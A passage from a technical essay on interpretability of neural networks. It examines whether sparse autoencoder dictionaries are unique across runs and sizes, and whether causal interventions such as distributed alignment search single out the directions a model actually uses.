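where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises large or numerous coefficients. As Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, point out, longer elements with smaller coefficients would reduce this penalty without making the code any sparser, so researchers fix the length of every element at one. *TopK* autoencoders have no penalty and simply keep the *k* largest coefficients for each input.

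Sparsity removes most of the ambiguity found in factor analysis. Suppose a dictionary has three elements, along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and every input activates two of them. The activations then fill three planes. Another dictionary that also uses two of three elements at a time covers only three planes, so they must be the same ones. Each element lies where two of the planes meet, so the elements of both dictionaries lie on the same three lines. Only their order and sign can differ, and non-negative coefficients usually settle the sign. However, the argument requires varied data, because if two elements only ever occurred together, any two directions in their plane would fit the data equally well.

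### Four elements for two concepts

With non-negative coefficients, an autoencoder needs separate elements for opposite directions. Here are two dictionaries for the two-unit layer, each with four elements:

| Dictionary | Elements | Active for past praise, (2,0) | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | (1,0), (0,1), (−1,0), (0,−1) | "past praise" | 2 |
| Separate properties | ±(1,1)/√2, ±(1,−1)/√2 | "positive" and "past" | 2.83 |

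Both dictionaries reconstruct all four states exactly. The penalty is lowest for the combinations, and no other dictionary can improve on them, because building a vector of length 2 from unit-length elements takes coefficients that add up to at least 2. A TopK autoencoder with *k* = 1 must also learn the combinations. With *k* = 2, both dictionaries have zero error, as do infinitely many others, so the training objective doesn't distinguish between them. Whether there is a single answer therefore depends on the researcher's choice of *k*.

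Every successful run with *k* = 1 will find the four combinations, so they are as well determined as dictionary entries can be. But the next layer may use only the sum of the two units, so a dictionary can be unique without containing the variables that the network uses.

The result also depends on the text. A neutral sentence in the past tense would have the activations (1,−1). The dictionary of combinations describes it as both past praise and past complaint, while the dictionary of separate properties uses only "past". If more than about 59% of sentences were neutral, the dictionary of separate properties would have the lower average penalty, even though the network had not changed.

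### Is the code unique if we know the dictionary?

Suppose two codes *z* and *z*′ each have at most *K* active elements and give the same activation vector under a dictionary *D*. Then *D*(*z* − *z*′) = 0, and *z* − *z*′ involves at most 2*K* elements. Codes this sparse are therefore unique if every set of up to 2*K* elements is linearly independent. The dictionary (1,0), (0,1), (1,1)/√2 fails this test for *K* = 2. If its elements meant "blue", "square" and "blue square", the vector (1,1) could be represented either by "blue" and "square" together or by "blue square" alone.

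A large dictionary has too many sets of 2*K* elements to check. A simpler test uses the *coherence μ*, the largest absolute inner product between two different elements of length one. The inner products among 2*K* elements form a matrix with ones on the diagonal and entries no larger than *μ* elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is at least 1 − (2*K* − 1)*μ*, so the elements are independent whenever

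*μ* < 1/(2*K* − 1).

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) also prove in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* that the true code then has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients among all codes that give the same vector.

To see how strict this is, take an autoencoder from Gemma Scope, a public collection, with 16,384 elements in the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The inner products of *m* unit vectors in *d* dimensions form a matrix with trace *m* and at most *d* nonzero eigenvalues, so its squared entries add up to at least *m*²/*d*. The diagonal accounts for *m* of this total, and the remaining *m*(*m* − 1) entries must supply the rest. This gives the *Welch bound*,

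*μ*² ≥ (*m* − *d*) / (*d*(*m* − 1)).

For this dictionary, *μ* is at least 0.0193, so the guarantee cannot apply beyond *K* = 26. Leask and colleagues list an average of 43.4 active elements for a Gemma Scope autoencoder of this size, so the guarantee does not cover it, and further training could not change that.

But the coherence condition is sufficient for unique codes, not necessary. If we drew the 16,384 directions at random, any 2,304 of them would almost certainly be linearly independent, so codes with up to 1,152 active elements would be unique. Yet the largest overlap would be about 0.12, so the condition would guarantee uniqueness only up to *K* = 4. Failing the condition is therefore weak evidence that codes are ambiguous.

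Even a unique sparse code may be of little use if the dictionary elements are nearly dependent, because a small error in the activations can then change the code completely. The *restricted isometry property* rules this out by requiring ‖*Dz*‖² to be close to ‖*z*‖² for every sufficiently sparse *z*.

### Is the dictionary itself unique?

In practice we have to learn the dictionary as well. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, cite uniqueness results by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) and by Hillar and Sommer (2015). These results show that if the active elements occur in sufficiently varied combinations, only one dictionary of a given size and number of active elements reproduces the data exactly. The argument is essentially the one about intersecting planes.

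Peng and colleagues extend this to rival dictionaries of other sizes. If the activations are exact sums of at most *K* features from a well-behaved dictionary, no rival that also satisfies their conditions can describe every input exactly with fewer than *K* active elements. A smaller rival must sometimes use at least 2*K*. They call the features in the original dictionary *atomic*.

The theorem assumes that every set of *K* features can occur together, with values that fill out the subspace they span. There are more than 10^120 ways to choose 40 elements from 16,384, and some combinations make no sense, such as a sentence whose overall sentiment is both positive and negative. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove that atomic features exist. They also note that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, which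 the theorem assumes.

According to their *recovery principle*, when a dictionary is too small and only approximately right, training recovers an atomic feature if it is common enough compared with the total frequency of all the features that don't fit in the dictionary. The guarantee is weak. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², the number of features the guarantee covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size. Autoencoders recovered many more in simulations. The theory also requires the correct number of active elements, which nobody knows for a real model.

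Even when the theory applies, it may not fix a feature's direction. Suppose "dog" is active only when "pet" is, with directions *a*_dog and *a*_pet. For any *λ* ≥ 0,

*z*_pet *a*_pet + *z*_dog *a*_dog = (*z*_pet + *λz*_dog)*a*_pet + *z*_dog(*a*_dog − *λa*_pet).

Both sides use two non-negative coefficients that are nonzero on exactly the same inputs, but the right-hand side gives "dog" a different direction for every *λ*. Peng and colleagues therefore claim only that a dictionary can recover *when* such features are active. Many concepts are special cases of others, so this is a substantial concession if we want to identify a feature with its direction.

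### Training the same autoencoder twice

If there is one right dictionary and training finds it, two runs should agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with 32,768 elements each on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the elements one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights. They counted an element as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

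The runs shared only 42% of their elements. The figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 elements trained on Llama 3 8B. Training for longer increased the agreement between runs, while using a larger dictionary or allowing more elements to be active at once reduced it. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the coefficients agreed more than TopK autoencoders. Across nine runs on Pythia, an average of about 35% of a run's elements had no counterpart in any other run.

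Some of the unmatched elements were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it was active. Unmatched elements were harder to interpret on average, but a single autoencoder will still miss some interpretable ones.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective, which has many local optima. The activations might still have a single best dictionary that training fails to find. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested several designs on artificial and real activations. They also compared the codes, because two runs can learn the same elements but combine them differently. In the "blue square" example, one encoder could represent (1,1) with two elements and another with one.

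The table shows their results for Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of 4,096 elements, 40 of them active at a time. The overlap is the number of elements active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of matched elements | Overlap of active elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| AbsTopK (allows negative coefficients) | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
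| iSAE (also penalises overlap between elements) | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK runs share about 23 of their 40 active elements on a typical input. Allowing negative coefficients raises this to about 31. Nelson and colleagues propose the iSAE to make dictionaries identifiable, but neither version was the most stable here, and the one with the most accurate reconstructions was the least stable. On the image model DINOv2, however, the iSAE with the ordinary encoder had the most consistent codes.

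The artificial data had the same size and sparsity, but Nelson and colleagues generated them from a known random dictionary. On these data, the iSAE with the five-step encoder was almost perfectly consistent, with an average cosine of 0.999 and an overlap of 0.997. So training can find a unique dictionary when there is one. Nelson and colleagues think that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle on real activations. Another possibility is that real activations are not sums of a few elements from a fixed list, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. (The comparison with TopK on artificial data is less informative, because their features could be negative and a non-negative dictionary would have needed twice as many elements.)

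Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders must nearly agree if their errors are small, their active elements occur in varied combinations, and the restricted isometry property holds for those combinations. The permitted disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. But the errors in the table are 15% to 18% of the activations' squared length, which may be large enough to allow very different dictionaries.

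### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether autoencoders find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared eight autoencoders trained on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 elements each. In *stitching*, they added an element from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error fell, the element carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice.

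Elements of the larger dictionary with a cosine below 0.7 to everything in the smaller one usually reduced the error when added to it. The 1,536-element dictionary had 657 elements unlike any in the 768-element dictionary. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete. Other elements resembled several elements of the smaller dictionary, as an element for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

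Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, whose training data are the elements of another autoencoder, to break such elements down. It had 2,304 elements and used an average of four to reconstruct each of 49,152 original elements. For example, it reconstructed the element for Albert Einstein as a sum of elements for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. A language model that saw descriptions of the parts picked the original from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

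The decomposition explained 55% of the variance among the original elements. This is far more than chance, since the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. The result shows that related elements share components. It doesn't show that the Einstein element is only a sum of those components, because the remaining 45% could include whatever is specific to Einstein.

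Peng and colleagues predict that splitting should eventually reverse. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 elements on two models that turn texts into vectors. For one model, a single element in the smallest dictionary responded to the prefixes *ah*, *ab*, *ap* and *as* in 88% to 100% of cases. With 2,048 elements, the most general *a* element responded to only 24% to 39% of cases with *ab*, *ap* and *as*, which now had their own elements. With 131,072, a general *a* element again responded to at least 93% of cases for each prefix, alongside elements for the individual prefixes. This drop did not occur when the smaller autoencoders were allowed as many active elements as the largest. At least in this case, the general feature seems to have disappeared because the autoencoder had too few active elements to represent it separately.

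About 70% of the elements in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger dictionary. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of size 16,384 on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of the elements matched. Principal components matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%.

These numbers are not far from Paulo and Belrose's 42%, although the two papers draw nearly opposite conclusions. Paulo and Belrose were testing whether there is one complete list of features, which would require almost every element to match. Peng and colleagues predicted only that many elements would match, especially common ones, and it is hard to say what percentage would have refuted this. The elements that persisted from size 4,096 would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so we can learn little about the rest from this result. Peng and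 colleagues used the models' final text embeddings rather than the residual stream.

Still, chance would not explain the matches, because in 3,072 dimensions a direction's best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07. Something in the activations must constrain the shared elements. It could be the model's own variables, or a regularity that the model doesn't use, of the kind Chughtai and Bushnaq describe.

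### Representational atoms and their inner product

Hu and colleagues define the basic units of a network, which they call *representational atoms*, as dictionary elements that reconstruct the activations sparsely and barely overlap. They recognise that overlap depends on the choice of inner product, so they derive one from the dictionary itself:

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ(*DDᵀ*)⁻¹*v*.

An invertible change of coordinates changes *D*, *u* and *v* together and leaves this value the same. This solves the problem of coordinates, but it makes the inner product a poor test of the dictionary, because if there are as many independent elements as dimensions, they are always orthogonal under this rule. In the two-unit layer, the rule makes the two units orthogonal, but it does the same for sentiment and tense and for the meaningless pair (3,1) and (−1,−1). With more elements than dimensions, they can't all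 be orthogonal, but the rule still whitens the dictionary, and whitening also made the nonsense categories in Golechha and colleagues' experiments look orthogonal.

Hu and colleagues use the coherence condition to measure *stability*, by which they mean whether elements are distinguishable, not whether two training runs agree. The strict condition has to hold for the pair of elements that overlaps most and for the least sparse input, so they replace both with quantiles. A stability of 99% means roughly that 99% of pairs overlap by less than 1/(2*K* − 1), where 99% of inputs use at most *K* elements.

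This removes the guarantee of uniqueness. Suppose every element in a dictionary of 221,000 had an exact duplicate. One could then divide each coefficient between the two copies in infinitely many ways, so no code would be unique. Yet fewer than one in 200,000 pairs of elements would be duplicates, so the stability score would hardly change.

The score also seems to measure sparsity more than anything about the learned directions. In 2,304 dimensions, about 37% of pairs of random directions satisfy the condition for *K* = 50, close to the 39% that TopK autoencoders with *K* = 50 scored on Gemma 2 2B. BiJumpReLU, the method Hu and colleagues propose, keeps a coefficient only if it is above a learned positive threshold or below a learned negative one. It scored 99.8%, but random directions would also reach that score if almost every input had at most eight active elements.

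BiJumpReLU explained 97% of the variance in the same activations, which random directions could not do with so few active elements. However, its dictionary had about 221,000 elements for 300,000 activation vectors per layer, so it may partly have memorised individual vectors. This concern is greater in another experiment, on how the atoms relate to human concepts, where a dictionary of about 147,000 elements represented about 123,000 words and phrases. Recovering one human category took an average of 62 atoms from all the layers of Gemma 2 2B. Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts, but we would also expect this result if many atoms each stood for only a few words.

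They also prove that an autoencoder with suitable thresholds can reproduce the activations exactly from the true atoms. The right dictionary is therefore among the possible solutions, but the proof does not establish that training will find it.

### Learning from pairs of inputs

*Sparse shift autoencoders* learn a dictionary from the differences between the activations of paired inputs. If two sentences differ in only a few concepts, what they share cancels, and the difference should need only a few dictionary elements. The method doesn't require labels for the concepts that changed.

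In the two-unit layer, this reverses the preference for combinations. Changing only the sentiment moves the activations by ±2(1,1), and changing only the tense moves them by ±2(1,−1). If every pair changes one concept, a dictionary of sentiment and tense needs one active element with a signed coefficient, while the unit axes need two. Sentiment and tense also give a smaller average sum of absolute coefficients for randomly chosen pairs, 2.83 against 3 for the units. Taking differences makes the concepts sparse because, although every sentence has a sentiment and a tense, each stays the same in half of all random pairs.

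These are displacement directions, which is what one wants for steering. But they now depend partly on the choice of pairs. If every pair turned past praise into present complaint, sentiment and tense would always change together, and the method would learn a single element along (1,0). To separate the concepts, the pairs must change them in enough different combinations.

### A tool or a list of real units?

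Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a useful way of dividing activation space. Leask and colleagues similarly recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, though they are unsure whether canonical units exist. Peng and colleagues expect larger autoencoders with the right sparsity to recover more of the real units.

For many tasks, the choice of dictionary makes little difference. When Nelson and colleagues tested how well a few dictionary elements could predict known concepts, their four designs for Pythia scored between 0.906 and 0.909, although the overlap between runs ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. Good scores also do not show that training discovered the directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting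 points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations.

Uniqueness matters more for other purposes, such as verifying that a model has no feature for deception. That requires a complete list of features, and a third of the elements in each of Paulo and Belrose's runs appeared in none of the others. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two autoencoders suggest different mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. This is right if each dictionary is supposed to list the variables the model computes with, but too strong if the dictionaries only describe activations.

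The evidence supports treating a whole dictionary as a tool, and treating the elements that recur across seeds, sizes and datasets as serious candidates for the model's features. To find out whether the model uses these elements, we have to look at the later layers.

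## Can interventions single out the direction a model uses?

The methods so far choose directions from a layer's activations. To test whether the later layers use a direction, we can change the activations along it and observe the output. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that many such interventions replace the activations in some subspace. The subspace is a single axis if we replace one neuron's activation and the whole space if we replace a layer's. But if we can choose any subspace, we can search for one that produces the outputs we expect, which makes it less clear that the network itself uses that subspace.

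### Swapping the variables of an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. Suppose we think a network computes "*p* and *q*" by first storing *p* and *q* as two separate variables. Under the theory, this description is correct only if each variable corresponds to a part of the network's state, and changing that part affects the network's output exactly as changing the variable affects the algorithm's output.

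Researchers test this with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on a *base* input, but replace part of its internal state with the same part from a run on a *source* input. If *p* is false and *q* is true in the base, and *p* is true in the source, copying *p* from the source changes the algorithm's output from false to true. Copying the corresponding part of the network's state should change the network's output in the same way. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

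Earlier methods assumed that each variable had its own group of units and tried the groups one by one. Geiger and colleagues replaced this with *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the parts to swap:

1. Hypothesise an algorithm with one or more intermediate variables.
2. Choose a site in the network and a number of dimensions, *k*, for each variable.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply both activation vectors by a rotation matrix *R*.
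4. Replace the first *k* rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm returns after the same swap. Adjust *R* by gradient descent to reduce the difference, while keeping the network's own weights fixed.
6. Score the final rotation by its interchange intervention accuracy.

If the columns of a matrix *V* are the *k* directions that we swap, the new activation vector is

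*h*′ = *h*_base + *VV*ᵀ(*h*_source − *h*_base).

In Geiger and colleagues' network for "*p* and *q*", swapping single units failed, but rotating the hidden pair back by 20 degrees made every swap succeed. DAS could learn this rotation, but any angle from about 14 to 23 degrees would also score perfectly, because the output depends only on whether the two hidden units add up to more than 1.8. A stricter score that compared the sums themselves would single out 20 degrees. How precisely an intervention determines a direction therefore depends on how strictly we score the output.

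### Equality and entailment

In their first main experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation. The answer is true for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and false for (A, B, C, C). The hypothesised algorithm checks whether the two objects in each pair are equal and then compares the two results.

With 16 units in the first layer and eight rotated coordinates for each relation, DAS reached 100% accuracy. A brute-force search over groups of adjacent units reached only 60%, and the unit-based alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. DAS could not fit every algorithm. When the only variable was the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 50%. These figures are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation.

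The second experiment used BERT, a language model that Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence entails another. The sentences differed in one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". A negation reverses the answer. At the ninth layer, 256 rotated coordinates for the relation between the words and another 256 for negation gave 100% accuracy. The closest alignment with individual units reached 51%. (The brute-force results for BERT are identical to those for the first experiment, which is probably a copying error.)

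Geiger and colleagues then searched inside these subspaces for finer variables. They could not find the identity of the first object inside the subspace for equality, but in BERT they could recover the identity of a word from the subspace for entailment with up to 98% accuracy. The entailment subspace had seemed to hold a variable for the relation, but its contents were closer to a record of the two words. A perfect score therefore does not show that the hypothesised variable is the most informative description of what the subspace contains.

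Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks that answered at chance. DAS could not improve interchange accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that DAS cannot create new behaviour from random structure. I find the experiment less reassuring, because a wide enough layer can contain directions that produce the desired outputs before the network has learned anything.

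### What a successful swap leaves open

DAS chooses a subspace, not a basis for it. If *Q* is any rotation of the *k* chosen directions among themselves, then

(*VQ*)(*VQ*)ᵀ = *VQQ*ᵀ*V*ᵀ = *VV*ᵀ,

so the intervention is the same. Suppose we hypothesise a variable with four values, one for each type of sentence in the two-unit layer, and give it two dimensions. DAS swaps the whole plane, and it makes no difference whether we describe that plane by its units or by sentiment and tense. To choose between them we need a finer hypothesis, as in the search for word identities, and the later layers must respond differently to its variables.

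Giving a variable a single dimension removes this freedom, but the method still depends on an inner product. In the original two-unit layer, swapping along (1,1) between past and present praise correctly changes nothing. But in the sheared version, the displacement direction for sentiment is (2,1), and swapping along it between the same two inputs moves past praise from (2,0) to (2.8,0.4), which raises its sentiment from 1 to 1.4. No other direction gives exact swaps either, because an exact swap must read the source along one direction and change the base along another, while DAS uses the same direction for both. More flexible maps remove this restriction but make it easier to fit a wrong hypothesis.

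### An effect through a silent unit

Even in coordinates that everyone accepts, a swap can succeed in a misleading way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. For an input *x*, the hidden state and output are

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*), *y* = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ = *x*.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the input to the output. Here are the results of copying different parts of the state for *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1:

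| Part copied | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| *h*₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The component along (1,1,0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying along (1,1,0)/√2 changes the output exactly as copying *h*₃ does, although copying *h*₁ or *h*₂ alone has no effect. For a source *x*′ and a base *x*, the projections differ by (*x*′ − *x*)/√2, so the swap adds (*x*′ − *x*)/2 to both *h*₁ and *h*₂. The difference comes from *h*₁, but it affects the output only through *h*₂, which is multiplied by 2, so the output changes by *x*′ − *x*. Makelov and colleagues call the *h*₁ direction *causally disconnected* and the *h*₂ direction *dormant*.

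No input produces (3,2,1) or (1,0,5), since *h*₁ and *h*₃ are always equal. Both swaps therefore leave the set of normal states, so leaving it cannot explain why only one of them is misleading.

The example also depends on the choice of coordinates, as Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. They rotate the hidden layer so that (1,1,0)/√2 becomes the first axis. The state is then approximately (0.71*x*, −1.22*x*, 0), and the output is 1.41 times the first coordinate plus 1.73 times the third. In this basis the supposedly illusory direction carries the input, the second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant, so the network's function does not make *h*₃ the correct choice.

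We need a reason to treat the units separately. Suppose *h*₁ and *h*₂ belong to one component and *h*₃ is a connection that bypasses it. Swapping the whole component gives (5,0,1), and the output stays at 1. Changing *x* has no effect on the output through this component, yet intervening on one direction inside it can produce the full effect.

### The learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model reads an unfinished sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, and it has to supply the other name. For example, if Mary and John go shopping together and John then hands some milk to someone, the right completion is "Mary". According to earlier research, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this record to find the other name.

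Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a representation of the name's position in the hidden activations of the eighth layer's feedforward network (MLP) and in the residual stream after that layer. The earlier research had not found that this MLP contributed significantly. They swapped activations between sentences that differed only in the order of the names and measured the percentage drop in the log odds of the right name against the repeated one. A drop of 0% means the swap has no effect on average, and a drop above 100% means the model on average prefers the repeated name.

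The MLP's output weights convert 3,072 hidden activations into 768 numbers, so changes to the activations along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the MLP's output. These dimensions form the *null space* of the weights, and the directions at right angles to it form the *row space*.

| Activations swapped | Reduction in log odds | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
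| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, yet swapping one learned direction inside it removed nearly half of the log odds. Most of this effect depended on the null-space part of the direction, which cannot affect anything by itself. The residual-stream direction retained most of its effect without its null-space part. (That direction also had more effect than the whole stream, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes.)

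Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream that leaves all later components unaffected, so as a substitute they used the null space of the query weights of the three heads that mainly perform the task. About 91% of the learned direction's length lay in the subspace those heads respond to, compared with about 50% for a random direction. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the heads' attention was most sensitive. This is good evidence for the residual-stream direction because it comes from how specific later components work, not only from the final answer.

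A control experiment makes the MLP result more convincing. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The direction they found in the random MLP reduced the log odds even more than the one in the trained MLP, although its effect cannot come from anything the MLP learned.

They expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between a component that records a concept and one that uses it. Such an MLP reads the concept from the residual stream, so its hidden activations usually contain a direction that varies with the concept. There is also a hidden direction that, through the output weights, pushes the stream along the direction the later component uses. DAS can learn a single direction that combines these two. In the simplest case the best combination weights them equally, and the learned direction came close, since its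 components in the null space and row space had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75.

The same thing happened with facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Intervening along one MLP direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the null-space part, and swapping the MLP's whole activation did almost nothing. This could explain why ROME, a method that edits facts through a small change to an MLP's output weights, also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact. For layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction.

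To detect such cases, they recommend repeating the swap with only the row-space part of the direction and checking whether inputs vary much more along the null-space part. They also compare the direction with the whole component, prefer sites that all the information must pass through, such as the residual stream, and look for components that write to the direction or respond to it.

### Is the null space a fault?

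Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They mainly argue that earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and nothing prevents those directions from having a component in the null space of the weights that follow. Suppose two units both hold sentiment, so that the state is (*s*, *s*), and the next layer uses only the first. When the sentiment changes, the state moves along (1,1), although the change in the second unit has no effect. Swapping along (1,1) therefore has exactly the same effect as changing the sentiment.

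This example shows that using the null space is not in itself a fault, and it does not count as one in the row-space test if we carry the test out correctly. The row-space part of (1,1) lies along (1,0), and swapping along (1,0) has the same effect on the next layer. More generally, for any linear weights, if we swap along the direction in which the activations move, removing the null-space part of that direction leaves the output of those weights unchanged.

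Wu and colleagues report the opposite for the three-unit network. By their calculation, the row-space part of the *h*₃ direction keeps only 20% of the effect, so even the obviously faithful direction fails the test. They split (0,0,1) into a null-space part (0,−0.4,0.8) and a row-space part (0,0.4,0.2), then swap along the second part without scaling it to length one. Since a swap uses the direction twice, once to read the difference and once to add it, the short vector reduces the effect twice. They claim in a footnote to their reply that scaling would make the result worse, but with a vector of length one, the hidden state becomes (1,1.6,1.8) and the output is 5, the full effect.

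The corrected test still does not support Makelov and colleagues' choice of *h*₃, because (1,1,0)/√2 has the same row-space direction and also passes. The output of this network depends on only one direction, so the test cannot distinguish between the two. Without scaling, the supposedly illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than *h*₃ does. The reply describes the network as an instance of multiple abstraction, because there are two correct ways to describe how the computation *x* − *x* + *x* copies the input.

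For GPT-2, Wu and colleagues argue that there was little effect to explain, because the learned MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of the answers. They consider this a failure to find the variable. They also note that the log odds can fall by half without changing behaviour, for example when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the right name was initially about 33 times as likely as the repeated one, and reducing the log odds by 46.7% brings this to roughly 6 times, which is a large change even if it rarely flips the answer. Several components share this task, so we should not expect one of them to flip the answer alone. Makelov and colleagues also found that a 100-dimensional MLP subspace flipped 13% of answers, so the problem will not always show up as low accuracy.

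The reply's criticism of the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The implied algorithm is just "return the answer from the source", and many directions might produce that result without generalising to other facts. Still, the experiment does support its main point, that a direction can change a fact where swapping the whole MLP does not.

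Wu and colleagues' own experiments support Makelov and colleagues' account of where GPT-2 stores the name's position. DAS reached about 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. It reached about 48% in that layer's attention output but 0% in single heads, which suggests that the position is spread over several heads. The two groups therefore agree on most of the facts, but they disagree about whether an effect that the network does not normally produce is evidence about its structure. Wu and colleagues would call a confirmed case of such an effect evidence of "latent causal structure".

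I think Wu and colleagues are right about the null space, and Makelov and colleagues are right about the MLP in GPT-2. If we only want to control the output, the direction works to the extent measured. If we want to know which part of the network carries the name's position, the result for the whole MLP matters more, because that swap copies everything that changes there. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could still contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel. They consider this unlikely for every MLP between the relevant heads, and the random weights make it seem even less likely that the model learned the cancellation.

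Removing the null space will not eliminate every misleading direction. *Parasite Features* (2026) argues that the part that distinguishes the inputs may encode a real feature that the network doesn't use for the task. Checking the size of the change is not enough either, because a swap along one direction never moves the activations farther than the natural difference between the two inputs (*Whose Effect Is It?*). *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting harmful interventions on cases where the answer is known.

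Huang and Hahn also argue that their method of finding subspaces avoids the misleading cases, because in those cases the chosen subspace shares a great deal of information with the rest of the space, and their method avoids such divisions. But in the three-unit network, this would also rule out separating *h*₃ from the other units, since *h*₁ and *h*₃ both equal *x*. Requiring independence can therefore exclude some misleading subspaces, but it does not find the one that carries the signal.

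### Equivalent steering vectors

The null space also appears in an argument about steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether a vector's effect on the output can show that it is the direction of a concept. Let *J* be the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the first-order change in every output score when the activations change slightly. Adding a steering vector *v* with strength *α* changes the scores by approximately *αJv*. If *Jv*₀ = 0, then

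*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*,

so *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same approximate effect. One can add any multiple of *v*₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a suitable *v*₀ to exist. A language model has tens of thousands of output scores and only a few thousand activations per layer, so *J* can respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this and argue that the *effective* rank of *J* is much lower. But a direction with a small effect still changes the output, so the vectors are then only approximately equivalent.

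The same *v*₀ must also work for every prompt, although *J* depends on the prompt. For example, after the last layer of a model with RMSNorm, a small change along the activation vector *h* has essentially no effect, because the normalisation removes the vector's length. But *h* points in a different direction for each prompt, so no single *v*₀ of this kind works for all of them. The proof assumes that prompts share a null space without showing that they do. Makelov and colleagues also failed to find a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that has no effect on any later component, which is another reason to doubt the assumption.

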